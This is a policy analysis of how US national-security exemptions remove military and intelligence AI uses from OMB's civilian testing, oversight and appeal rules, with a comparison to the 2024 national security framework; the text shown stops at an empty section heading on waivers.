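# National-security exemptions from civilian AI risk-management rules

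## What a national security system is and how exemptions are written

Governments in the United States and Europe have written rules for how public agencies, and the companies that supply them, must test and oversee artificial intelligence. A US civilian agency that relies on AI for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety must test the system beforehand, assess its likely impact, monitor it in use and keep it under human oversight. These requirements come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies. Most rules of this kind exclude military, intelligence and other national-security work.

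Civilian, military and intelligence agencies now use the same commercial products. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available, can summarize benefit claims for one agency and intercepted messages for another. In the United States, a rule that requires the civilian agency to test the model before relying on it may not bind the military or intelligence agency. The first question is whether the model runs inside a "national security system", a term that Congress devised for buying and securing computers long before such models existed. The OMB rules do not apply inside such a system, so any duty to test must come from another source.

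### The six tests

Congress defines the term in section 3552(b)(6) of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. The definition covers any information system that an agency uses or operates, and also any that a contractor or other organization uses or operates on the agency's behalf, so a model that a company hosts for the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) can qualify. The statute gives each test in a single line. Barker (2003), in *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System*, filled in the meaning for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes technical standards. A system qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

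1. Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities. Barker takes these to be everything that intelligence agencies may do under Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs their work.
2. It involves cryptologic activities related to national security. These include intercepting foreign signals and protecting the government's own national security communications.
3. It involves command and control of military forces, which is the authority that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces in planning and directing operations.
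4. It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system. Barker counts the weapons of US forces, any weapon of mass destruction, and tools for attacking computer networks.
5. It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.
6. The agency protects it at all times under the procedures for classified information.

The only exception Congress made is to the fifth test, which does not cover systems for routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management. The other tests still apply to these systems, so a payroll program on a classified network qualifies under the sixth.

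Barker's reading is wider than the statute in two places. The statutory exception removes a system "to be used for routine administrative and business applications", while Barker removes only one that an agency uses *exclusively* for them. The statute also requires protection at all times under classified procedures, but under Barker's checklist a system need only store, process or communicate classified information. The first difference matters for general-purpose models. An assistant that both drafts leave forms and helps plan a resupply of deployed troops is not exclusively routine, and it meets Barker's version of the fifth test once the mission depends on it.

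Each agency decides for itself whether a system is a national security system. The agency head names an information security official, who may use Barker's checklist or another method as long as the decision rests only on the statutory definition. The manager of a military or intelligence mission can also declare an existing system critical, which gives it national security status until the mission ends. If the agency that owns the system disagrees, either side can take the matter to OMB and to the interagency committee that oversees these systems. Barker provides no way for anyone outside the government to contest a designation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a working group to determine which civilian agency systems are national security systems, which suggests that those agencies were still unsure 23 years after Barker's checklist.

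### Why these systems have their own rules

The first five tests come from purchasing law. The Brooks Act of 1965 put federal computer purchases under the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency. In 1981 the Warner Amendment exempted certain Pentagon purchases from that control. Its text in the U.S. Code already contained the exception for routine business uses.

Disputes over the boundary began within months. In *Agreement Needed on DOD Guidelines for Exempting Certain ADP Equipment* (1982), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the Pentagon's interim guidelines and found the "critical" category very broad and perhaps open to abuse, because it included mapping, airlift, port facilities and military communications. GAO also cited an upgrade to the Military Airlift Command's "command and control" system that in fact improved passenger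 reservations. It advised the Pentagon to agree on the boundary with OMB and the General Services Administration instead of setting it alone. By the time of GAO's *ADP Procurement* (1986), the Pentagon had made 141 purchases under the amendment, and GAO found no significant difference from ordinary purchases in total time or in the share open to competition.

The sixth test has its origin in secrecy. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's own, had traditionally protected classified information, including on computers. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a 1984 directive from President Reagan empowered a committee under a Pentagon chairman, with the NSA director as "National Manager", to set policy for systems holding "other sensitive information" as well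 as classified material. The directive reached into civilian agencies, and Congress objected. The 1987 act made NIST's predecessor responsible for civilian computer standards, but not for classified systems or those covered by the Warner Amendment. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, an account by a privacy advocacy group, says the act limited the NSA to technical assistance on the civilian side. The two regimes were therefore separated partly to keep a military intelligence agency out of civilian computing, as well as to shield military computing from civilian regulators.

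Congress joined the two strands into today's definition in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. The U.S. House of Representatives (2002) wrote in its committee report on the act that agencies would run national security systems independently of OMB and NIST requirements, but must secure them with "the same risk-based management approach" and the same accountability as everyone else. Congress meant to change who writes the rules, and nothing in the report suggests that the rules should be weaker. The committee was more lenient about oversight, however, and dropped an earlier requirement to audit evaluations of these systems. Under the current U.S. Code, only an entity that the agency head designates may perform the evaluation.

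### Who sets the rules

Section 3553 of the U.S. Code removes nearly all of OMB's and the Department of Homeland Security's information-security powers over national security systems. OMB still oversees agencies' compliance with the statute and reports to Congress each year. Congress delegated OMB's policymaking powers over certain Pentagon and intelligence systems to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community. These are systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission, whether or not they meet the six tests. Each agency head remains responsible for the agency's own national security systems.

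The Committee on National Security Systems sets the rules common to all of these systems. President Trump re-established it in June 2026 through the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). Its four members are the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the NSA, who all act through deputies or chief information officers. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Agencies must comply with the committee's directives, and NIST's cybersecurity standards apply as a minimum unless the committee provides otherwise. The NSA director, who remains National Manager, advises the committee, sets minimum requirements for cryptography, assesses security across the government and can issue emergency directives when a serious threat appears. OMB supervises compliance at civilian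 agencies that own such systems, except in components that belong to the intelligence community.

All of this concerns cybersecurity. An agency could encrypt a model's traffic, restrict access to it, patch its servers and satisfy every directive of the committee, and the model could still give analysts wrong answers. The definition used in AI policy comes from cybersecurity, where separate rules replaced the civilian ones. No equivalent rules for AI testing existed when the definition was borrowed.

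The cybersecurity regime is still a useful comparison because it specifies who can waive a requirement and who must be told. Under a provision reproduced in the U.S. Code, the head of an intelligence agency may exempt a system from the cybersecurity requirements, but only under procedures set by the National Manager. Each year, the National Manager and the Director of National Intelligence must report every exemption and its justification to the congressional intelligence committees. The reports may be classified, so the public may never see them, though the committees do.

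### Three ways to write an exemption

A drafter can take national-security work out of a rule by system, by agency or by purpose.

OMB's current AI rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), exempt AI that works as a component of a national security system, regardless of which agency owns the system. The State Department's classified network is therefore exempt, while an unclassified Pentagon personnel system is still covered.

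An exemption by agency depends only on which agency is involved. The same memorandum excuses the Pentagon and the intelligence community from listing their most important AI uses in the public strategies that other large agencies must write. This kind of exemption is easy to apply because nobody has to classify individual systems, but it covers an agency's routine work as well as its secret work.

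The EU AI Act of 2024 bases its exemption on purpose. It excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever kind of organization uses them, so a private contractor can qualify as well as a ministry. This test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its purpose depends on what the user is doing at the time, and outsiders usually cannot see that.

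These categories overlap. Five of the six American tests depend on a system's function, operation or use, or on the mission it serves, so an exemption by system is largely an exemption by purpose. The first test comes close to an exemption by agency, because Barker defines intelligence activities by what the intelligence agencies have authority to do.

Exemptions also differ in how much they remove. Title 40 of the U.S. Code exempts national security systems from most federal rules on acquiring information technology, but it keeps the sections on results-based management, chief information officers and accountability, and applies those on capital planning "to the extent practicable". President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity exempted national security systems from its own requirements, but ordered the Pentagon to adopt requirements for them that were at least as strict, with exceptions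 for "unique mission needs". With a clause like that, the gap left by an exemption lasts only until the replacement requirements are adopted, rather than until someone chooses to write them.

### How much force each kind of rule has

When a system is exempt from the civilian rules, anything from an act of Congress to a statement of intent may apply instead. The table ranks these kinds of rule by how widely they bind and how hard they are to remove.

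| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Who can enforce it in court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Sometimes a person whom a violation has injured |
| Presidential memorandum | The president, at any time | In practice, almost nobody |
| Department directive | The head of the department | Almost nobody, except at times a person whose own rights the directive protects |
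| Contract term | The agency and the supplier by agreement; the agency can also end the contract | The agency and the supplier |
| Voluntary principle | Whoever adopted it | Nobody |

A statute survives a change of president, but Congress can amend it, as it did section 3553 four times between 2015 and 2021. A statute's higher legal rank helps less in court than one might expect, because a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, which is hard when the use of the system is secret. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, also does not cover military authority exercised in the field in time of war. Enforcement of much of defense law depends instead on Congress, which can demand reports, hold hearings and withhold money.

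A presidential memorandum can bind every executive agency at once, including the intelligence agencies, and a president can rescind it just as quickly. The White House rescinded both a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum on the security of national security systems in a single sentence of its June 2026 memorandum. The 2026 memorandum also provides that no implementing measure may impede the conduct or support of Pentagon or intelligence activities, which gives an agency an argument against almost any requirement it finds burdensome. Presidents also tend to rule out lawsuits expressly. Biden's 2021 order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, and a Clinton order on information technology has a similar clause. OMB memoranda rank a little lower. A later director can replace one, as Vought did with the 2024 version, and Vought's memorandum also creates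 no rights for the public.

The departments' own directives rank below these, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Superiors enforce directives through the chain of command, which can be very effective in a military organization, and a detailed directive may constrain an officer more than a statute that requires only an annual report. But a department can rewrite its own directives.

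Contract terms bind only the agency and its supplier, the company that provides the model. They are also the only kind of rule here that gives a private company a regular path to a judge. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a supplier can bring a claim, usually for money, before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. A supplier's usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the model, is enforceable this way only to the extent that the contract incorporates it. Members of the public who would benefit from a testing requirement in the contract ordinarily cannot sue to enforce it and may not know it exists.

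Voluntary principles have force only when someone writes them into one of the other instruments. This matters for national security systems because Vought refers agencies that run them to existing policies and names three: a Pentagon strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, and Directive 3000.09. Of these, only Directive 3000.09 is a department directive, and it concerns weapons.

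## The OMB memoranda on federal use of AI, 2024 to 2025

OMB's exemption for national security systems originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required OMB to write rules for how federal agencies use AI, but section 10.1(i) excluded AI "used as a component of a national security system" from those rules. A separate presidential memorandum was to set risk-management practices for that AI. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but OMB kept the exemption in the rules that replaced Biden's.

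### The 2024 rules

As OMB's director, Young (2024) issued the first rules in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually cited as M-24-10. The memorandum covered two kinds of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. "Rights-impacting" AI was a principal basis for decisions about a particular person's or organization's civil rights, opportunities or access to services. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for both kinds or stop using the AI. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time.

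A single sentence in Young's memorandum exempted AI that was a component of a national security system. Two other exceptions depended on the agency. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices on any system, though the memorandum encouraged them to. The Pentagon did not have to list its AI uses individually in a public inventory, the way civilian agencies do, but it did have to publish yearly totals showing how many uses the memorandum covered, how many of those affected rights or safety, and how far they complied.

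### OMB's legal explanation

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on a draft, summarizes objections to these exceptions. Some commenters thought the definition of a national security system was so broad that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national security purpose, and they expected this to happen in law enforcement and immigration. Others asked OMB to cover systems that do both national security and civilian work, or that civilian and intelligence agencies share. Still others wanted no exceptions for the Pentagon or the intelligence community.

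OMB kept every exception. It replied that including national security systems would be inappropriate "given the legal authorities under which this guidance is being issued", and quoted section 10.1(i). For the exceptions that depend on the agency, it also cited the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. That act does not cover the intelligence community, and its inventory requirement does not apply to the Pentagon.

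This is right as a statement of what OMB could do in March 2024, since OMB works for the president and could not override a direct instruction. But most of the limit came from the president, who could have written section 10.1(i) differently. OMB describes the limits in the 2022 act as concerning particular agencies, not national security systems as such. OMB also relied on the AI in Government Act of 2020, which requires it to issue AI guidance to the head of each agency and defines "agency" to include the military departments.

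The best statutory argument for OMB's position, which OMB did not make, is that its long-standing power over agencies' information technology comes from the Paperwork Reduction Act, whose definition of information technology excludes national security systems. OMB would therefore have had a weak legal basis for regulating those systems on its own initiative, though a presidential order would probably have made that basis much stronger.

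OMB's later actions also suggest that the exemption is mostly a policy choice. Vought's M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, repeats the exemption word for word, although the order that OMB had cited as the reason for it was no longer in force. The memorandum contains no legal argument for the exemption, only a note that other policy governs these systems. Eight months later, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, again exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the new requirements to them "to the extent practicable". That memorandum, M-26-04, carries out an executive order of July 2025 and has no exception for intelligence agencies. A president can apparently extend OMB's AI rules to those agencies by executive order.

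In 2024, OMB also told critics that agencies could not designate national security systems lightly. The statute limits the grounds for designation, and designated systems must meet stringent cybersecurity requirements. For those requirements, OMB cited a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum, both of which Trump rescinded in June 2026. Having to meet such requirements may well deter an agency from relabeling a benefits database to avoid an impact assessment, but it does not make up for the missing AI tests when a system does qualify.

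One commenter doubted that OMB could order an agency to stop using AI. OMB answered that the 2020 and 2022 acts, together with its older powers, gave it that authority. But it rejected others' proposal to make budget approvals depend on compliance. An agency that breaks the rules therefore faces OMB's general oversight but no fixed penalty.

### What M-25-21 requires

M-25-21 merges the two earlier kinds of AI into one category, "high-impact AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the category as a way to track uses that need "heightened due diligence", and promises that accountability will follow the existing process for government IT without new layers of approval. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

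- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including information marked as sensitive or classified

Fifteen categories of use, from traffic control to asylum decisions, are presumed to be high-impact. An agency official can rebut the presumption by sending written documentation to the agency's chief AI officer, who must show it to OMB on request. Under the stricter M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, after a documented risk assessment, and the officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

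For a high-impact use, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. **Testing before deployment.** The tests must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in the real world, and the agency must also plan how to reduce the risks. An agency without access to the model's code or training data must find another way, such as querying the service and examining the answers.
2. **An impact assessment.** It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
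3. **Monitoring in use.** The agency looks for declining performance, security problems and harmful effects, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. **Training.** Operators must learn to interpret the particular system's output and manage its risks.
5. **Human oversight.** The level must suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Review and appeal.** People affected by a decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
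7. **Feedback.** End users and the public can comment on the use, where appropriate, and the agency uses what they tell it.

The first practice is the most relevant to frontier models, because agencies usually use them through a supplier's service and cannot inspect them. The memorandum sets no minimum number of tests and no accuracy threshold, so an agency could satisfy its wording with a few hundred well-chosen queries or with much less thorough testing. The independent reviewer who might object works for the same agency.

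M-24-10 had a longer list of requirements than M-25-21. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to tell people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision, let them opt out in favor of a human where practicable, measure whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, and consult affected communities. M-25-21 does not require notice or give people a general right to opt out, but its impact assessment must still describe how the agency plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination.

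Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the seven practices. An agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not comply, and must also stop any such use whose risk it cannot properly reduce. Each agency judges its own compliance. OMB can ask for the documentation at any time or review it with the annual inventory.

M-25-21 exempts pilot programs from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and tracks them centrally. Participants must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum does not define "limited," so a pilot with thousands of users over many months might qualify. M-24-10 had a narrower exclusion, which covered agencies that were only evaluating a product for purchase or running the required tests, and generally did not extend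 to real-world use.

Only the chief AI officer can grant waivers, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system and its context, that meeting a requirement would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver must be recertified every year. The officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification as far as law and policy allow. OMB learns of waivers after they are granted and does not approve them. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency, which is awkward when the ground for a waiver is that a safeguard impedes operations.

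### What the exceptions remove

The broadest exception in M-25-21 is still the one for national security systems. It exempts AI used in those systems from the whole memorandum, including the duty to determine whether a use is high-impact. The exception depends on where the AI "is being used", so a model's exemption on a classified network does not extend to the same model on an unclassified one. On the classified network, even a routine task such as drafting an officer's leave request is exempt, because the model is a component of a national security system.

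Intelligence agencies are exempt from sections 4(a) and 4(b) for all their other systems. Section 4(a) contains the test for high-impact AI, the duty to stop, the conditions for pilots, and the rules on waivers and reporting, and section 4(b) contains the seven practices. An intelligence agency can therefore use an untested hiring tool without a waiver. Vought encourages these agencies to follow the practices anyway, as Young did. The exception covers the "elements" of the intelligence community that the statute lists. Several of them belong to the Pentagon, including the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence arms of the military services, but the exception does not cover the rest of the department. A freestanding agency such as the CIA must still appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan, though the plan has little to cover.

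The Pentagon's own exception is narrower. The department does not have to inventory its individual uses of AI, but the seven practices, the duty to stop and the waiver rules all apply to its ordinary systems. M-25-21 drops the 2024 requirement for yearly totals. The OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also excused the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from certifying certain listed uses by December 22, 2025. The Pentagon still has to publish summaries of its waivers, but without a list of high-impact uses to compare them with, readers cannot tell whether the department follows every practice or has failed to classify its uses properly.

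For the systems it exempts, M-25-21 offers only footnote 8, which cites three existing Pentagon and intelligence policies. M-24-10 cited the same three, but its footnote first listed the presidential memorandum that Biden's order had promised. That memorandum was the only listed item meant to require risk management across all national security systems, and Vought left it out of M-25-21. A different presidential memorandum now addresses these agencies. It also calls for closer partnerships with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

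One of the 2025 memorandum's fifteen presumed high-impact categories covers physical force and other means, such as cyberattacks, that an agency uses "for attack or active defense" outside a test setting and that could seriously injure people. M-24-10 had a similar entry for "applying kinetic force". Despite this category, the Pentagon does not have to test its targeting software under OMB's rules. The software meets several of the six tests for a national security system, so it falls outside the 2025 memorandum and cannot be high-impact under it.

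The entry can still cover some AI uses, mainly those involving force by civilian agencies. For example, a law enforcement agency might rely on AI to decide when to disable a drone over a crowd. If the system is unclassified and no military or intelligence mission depends on it, M-25-21 applies on Barker's reading, because the agency's equipment does not count as a weapon. But the statutory phrase "a weapon or weapons system" does not limit whose weapon it must be, so an agency that wanted to avoid the seven practices could argue that its drone interceptor qualifies. Offensive cyber tools, which Barker does count as weapons, probably fall outside M-25-21 on either reading.

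The definition of high-impact AI includes effects on classified information, but a system that an agency protects at all times under classified procedures is already exempt. This part of the definition can still apply to an unclassified system that affects classified material indirectly, such as one that decides who may enter a building where an agency stores it.

### Rules for buying AI

An agency that wants to test a commercial model needs documentation and cooperation from the supplier, and it should secure both before signing the contract. Memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), directed agencies to identify their contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI by November 1, 2024, and to bring them into compliance a month later. It exempted AI bought for use in national security systems and exempted intelligence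 agencies from all of its requirements.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) replaced it on the same day as M-25-21 and kept both exceptions. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to existing contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. Before buying, an agency must identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and, as far as practicable, judge whether any are likely to be high-impact. Contracts must permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent.

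Of the two April 2025 memoranda, M-25-21 has a national security exemption that depends on where the AI is being used, while the exemption in M-25-22 depends on what the agency acquired it for. If the Pentagon buys a model for a classified planning system and later gives its personnel office access on an unclassified network, M-25-21 then requires testing, monitoring and an appeals process for personnel decisions. But because the original purchase was exempt from M-25-22, nobody had to ask whether the model would be used for such decisions or negotiate for the information needed to test that use.

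OMB's later memorandum, Vought's M-26-04, is about political bias more than safety. It requires contracts for large language models to address two principles from Trump's order: that models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and that developers do not build partisan judgments into them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Some of the information agencies can obtain under the memorandum could be useful to a safety tester. Agencies must ask suppliers for their usage policies and for a model, system or data card, in which developers report known risks and evaluation scores. They may ask for more, including the results of adversarial testing for bias, but the memorandum does not require them to run their own tests.

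M-25-21 was still the governing policy in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply it.

### One model, four users

A hypothetical in which four offices use the same frontier model shows the combined effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to assess benefit claims. A Pentagon personnel office uses it on an unclassified network to screen civilian applicants and recommend promotions. A military targeting cell uses it on a classified network to propose targets. An intelligence agency uses it to screen job applicants on an unclassified system that meets none of the six tests. In each case the output is a principal basis for the decision, and none of the uses is a pilot.

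| User | Minimum practices | Who can waive them | Public record required | OMB contract rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' benefits | All seven | The department's chief AI officer | Inventory entry; summaries of any waivers | M-25-22 and M-26-04 |
| Pentagon personnel | All seven | The Pentagon's chief AI officer | Summaries of any waivers | M-25-22 and M-26-04 |
| Targeting cell | None | No waiver needed | None | None; M-26-04 encouraged |
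| Intelligence agency hiring | None; all seven encouraged | No waiver needed | None for this use | M-26-04 only |

The veterans' case is the simplest. Deciding benefits is a presumed high-impact use, so the department must test the model on realistic claims, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and keep them in charge. It must also take feedback and, when a claim is denied, give the veteran a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Without testing or a waiver, the department must stop using the model for claims.

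The personnel office has the same duties, because federal employment decisions are also on the list. The duties do not apply if the office concludes that the model's output is not a principal basis for its decisions, and OPM has made that conclusion easier to reach. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* gives agencies guidance on common hiring uses. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM considers most AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants or review files before an offer not to be high-impact. OPM reasons that the official's own review justifies the decision when the official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result.

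M-25-21 provides that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, and OPM accepts that oversight alone does not settle the matter. OPM's argument therefore depends on how thorough the review is. If the model ranks 2,000 applicants and an official carefully reads only the top 20 files, the official has independently reviewed 20 decisions, and the ranking alone has decided the outcome for the other 1,980 people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raised a related objection, telling FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the risk-management practices, and that many agencies had already used this logic in their inventories. The Pentagon does not publish an inventory, so outsiders would have trouble finding out whether its personnel offices do the same.

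OMB requires nothing of the targeting cell, even though the cell's output could lead to deaths, the same model failed the veterans department's tests, and OMB lists attack as a presumed high-impact use. Any duty to test has to come from military policy, a statute or the contract.

The intelligence agency's hiring tool does much the same job as the Pentagon's, and a rejected applicant loses just as much. But M-25-21 does not require the agency to test the tool, assess its impact or offer an appeal. The agency must still ensure that the contract addresses truthfulness and political neutrality, because M-26-04 makes no exception for intelligence agencies. If the agency moves the tool to a network that it protects at all times using procedures for classified information, the contract requirement also becomes voluntary.

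## The 2024 national security framework and its repeal

From October 2024 to June 2026, the United States had separate rules for the systems that OMB's memoranda leave out. Before these rules appeared, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, had warned that OMB's exemptions and waivers raised "the specter of a two-tiered approach" with only weak protections in national security work. On October 24, 2024, the White House issued the memorandum that Biden had promised in his 2023 order, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It mostly assigns tasks to agencies. The detailed rules are in a companion document released with it, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework has four "pillars": restrictions on use, minimum practices,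 cataloguing and monitoring, and training and accountability.

NSM-25, reproduced in full in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), describes the framework as a counterpart to M-24-10 and calls for the two to be as consistent as possible. Only the president could change NSM-25, but the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, could revise the framework. In Just Security's collection of expert reactions, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, welcomed this arrangement because it allowed the rules to change along with the technology.

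The framework covered AI used as a component of a national security system, whichever agency owned the system, and provided that either OMB's rules or its own would govern every federal use of AI. However, M-24-10 excused intelligence agencies' other systems from its minimum practices, and the framework did not cover them. For those systems, agencies had only a general duty under NSM-25 to monitor and reduce the risks of their AI.

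### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The first pillar banned nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose of:

- profiling, targeting or tracking people based solely on their exercise of legal rights such as free expression
- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantaging someone because of ethnicity, sex, disability, religion or a similar characteristic
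- inferring a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting government staff
- inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political identity or similar traits from biometric data alone
- estimating collateral damage and casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel
- making the final decision on someone's immigration status or entry to the country
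- issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons

The framework was stricter than the civilian rules on prohibited uses of AI. The law firm Covington noted that OMB's 2024 memoranda contain no categorical bans. In *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, Liang (2024) writes that agencies could not waive the framework's prohibitions. Liang adds that three weeks after the framework appeared, Biden and President Xi of China renewed their commitment to human control of nuclear decisions.

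Some of the bans added little, such as the one on unlawfully suppressing speech, which was already illegal. In the Just Security collection, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) both objected to the word "solely" in the first ban, because an agency can usually cite some factor besides a person's speech. Toomey said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long evaded similar limits this way. The bans on casualty estimates and intelligence reports were in effect conditions, since an agency could go ahead once it had tested the system or added the warning. The condition on casualty estimates was still important because it required agencies to test military AI and no official could waive it, although the framework did not define "rigorous" testing.

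Most sensitive uses fell into the high-impact category, which an agency could pursue with safeguards. Breaking Defense (2024), a trade publication, described the policy as regulating sensitive uses and not banning them. A use was high-impact when the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, human or civil rights, privacy or safety. The framework presumed this when AI controlled or significantly influenced any of the following:

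- identifying or tracking people in real time, from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where the label could affect the person's safety, liberty, job or immigration status
- determining someone's immigration classification or entry
- handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material that might unintentionally become usable as a weapon
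- running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended operation, uncontrolled spread or damage to critical infrastructure
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

The presumption also covered the uses listed in M-24-10, but only if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. M-24-10 listed the use of force, for example, but that entry did not create a presumption for a strike on foreigners abroad. The agency then had to decide for itself whether the use met the general definition.

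Under the framework, the hypothetical targeting cell, to which OMB's rules do not apply, could not have used its model to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing. If the model classified individuals as threats, the presumption and the minimum practices would have applied. If it proposed buildings or vehicles as targets, the cell would have had to judge whether the risk to safety was significant, and it is hard to see how it could have concluded that the risk was not. For AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, the framework deferred to Directive 3000.09.

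A separate category protected federal employees, service members and people with a job offer from an agency. It covered AI that was a significant basis for decisions on matters such as hiring, promotion, dismissal or medical diagnosis. Department heads could add to all of these lists. They had to publish the categories they added, but could put sensitive ones in a classified annex.

### The minimum practices compared

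Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following the practices for new and existing high-impact AI. The table compares these practices with the civilian rules in M-24-10, which applied when the framework appeared, and in M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10.

| Practice | 2024 framework | Civilian rules | The framework was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In a realistic context; otherwise no use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes | Equal |
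| Impact assessment | Purpose, data quality, ways the AI could fail; benefits must meaningfully outweigh remaining risks | Similar content; under M-25-21 a named official signs to accept the risk | Roughly equal |
| Independent review | "To the extent practicable" | Required | Weaker |
| Discrimination | Check for unequal performance across groups and reduce it | Similar in M-24-10 for rights-impacting AI; M-25-21 asks for a plan to reduce harms | Equal to 2024, stronger than 2025 |
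| Training | On the particular system, with measures against overreliance | On the particular system | Equal or slightly stronger |
| Human oversight | Clear accountability; senior approval for the riskiest uses | Suited to the use; fail-safe where practicable | Stronger on approval, weaker on fail-safes |
| Monitoring | Regular tests and periodic human review | Much the same | Equal |
| Reports by staff of unsafe use | Protected internal channels | Not among the seven practices | Stronger |
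| Notice and appeal | For federal personnel only | Appeal for anyone affected; M-24-10 also required notice | Weaker for the public |
| Feedback | From the affected workforce | From end users and the public | Weaker |

The framework also lacked M-25-21's general exemption for pilot programs. It encouraged pilots, with strong monitoring, as the last stage of testing. It excluded only narrower activities, such as basic research, controlled tests and evaluations of products an agency was not yet using in its operations.

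The framework's requirements for assessing an AI system were close to the civilian rules, but its protections for the people affected were clearly weaker. A soldier whose security clearance was denied with the help of AI was supposed to receive notice and, where practicable, a human review. A traveler whom the same model had placed on a watchlist was entitled to neither, and the framework did not provide even for delayed notice. An agency has an obvious reason not to alert a suspect under investigation. Toomey conceded in the Just Security collection that the timing and form of notice may depend on the context, but argued that this does not justify denying people any notice or redress.

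### Waivers and internal checks

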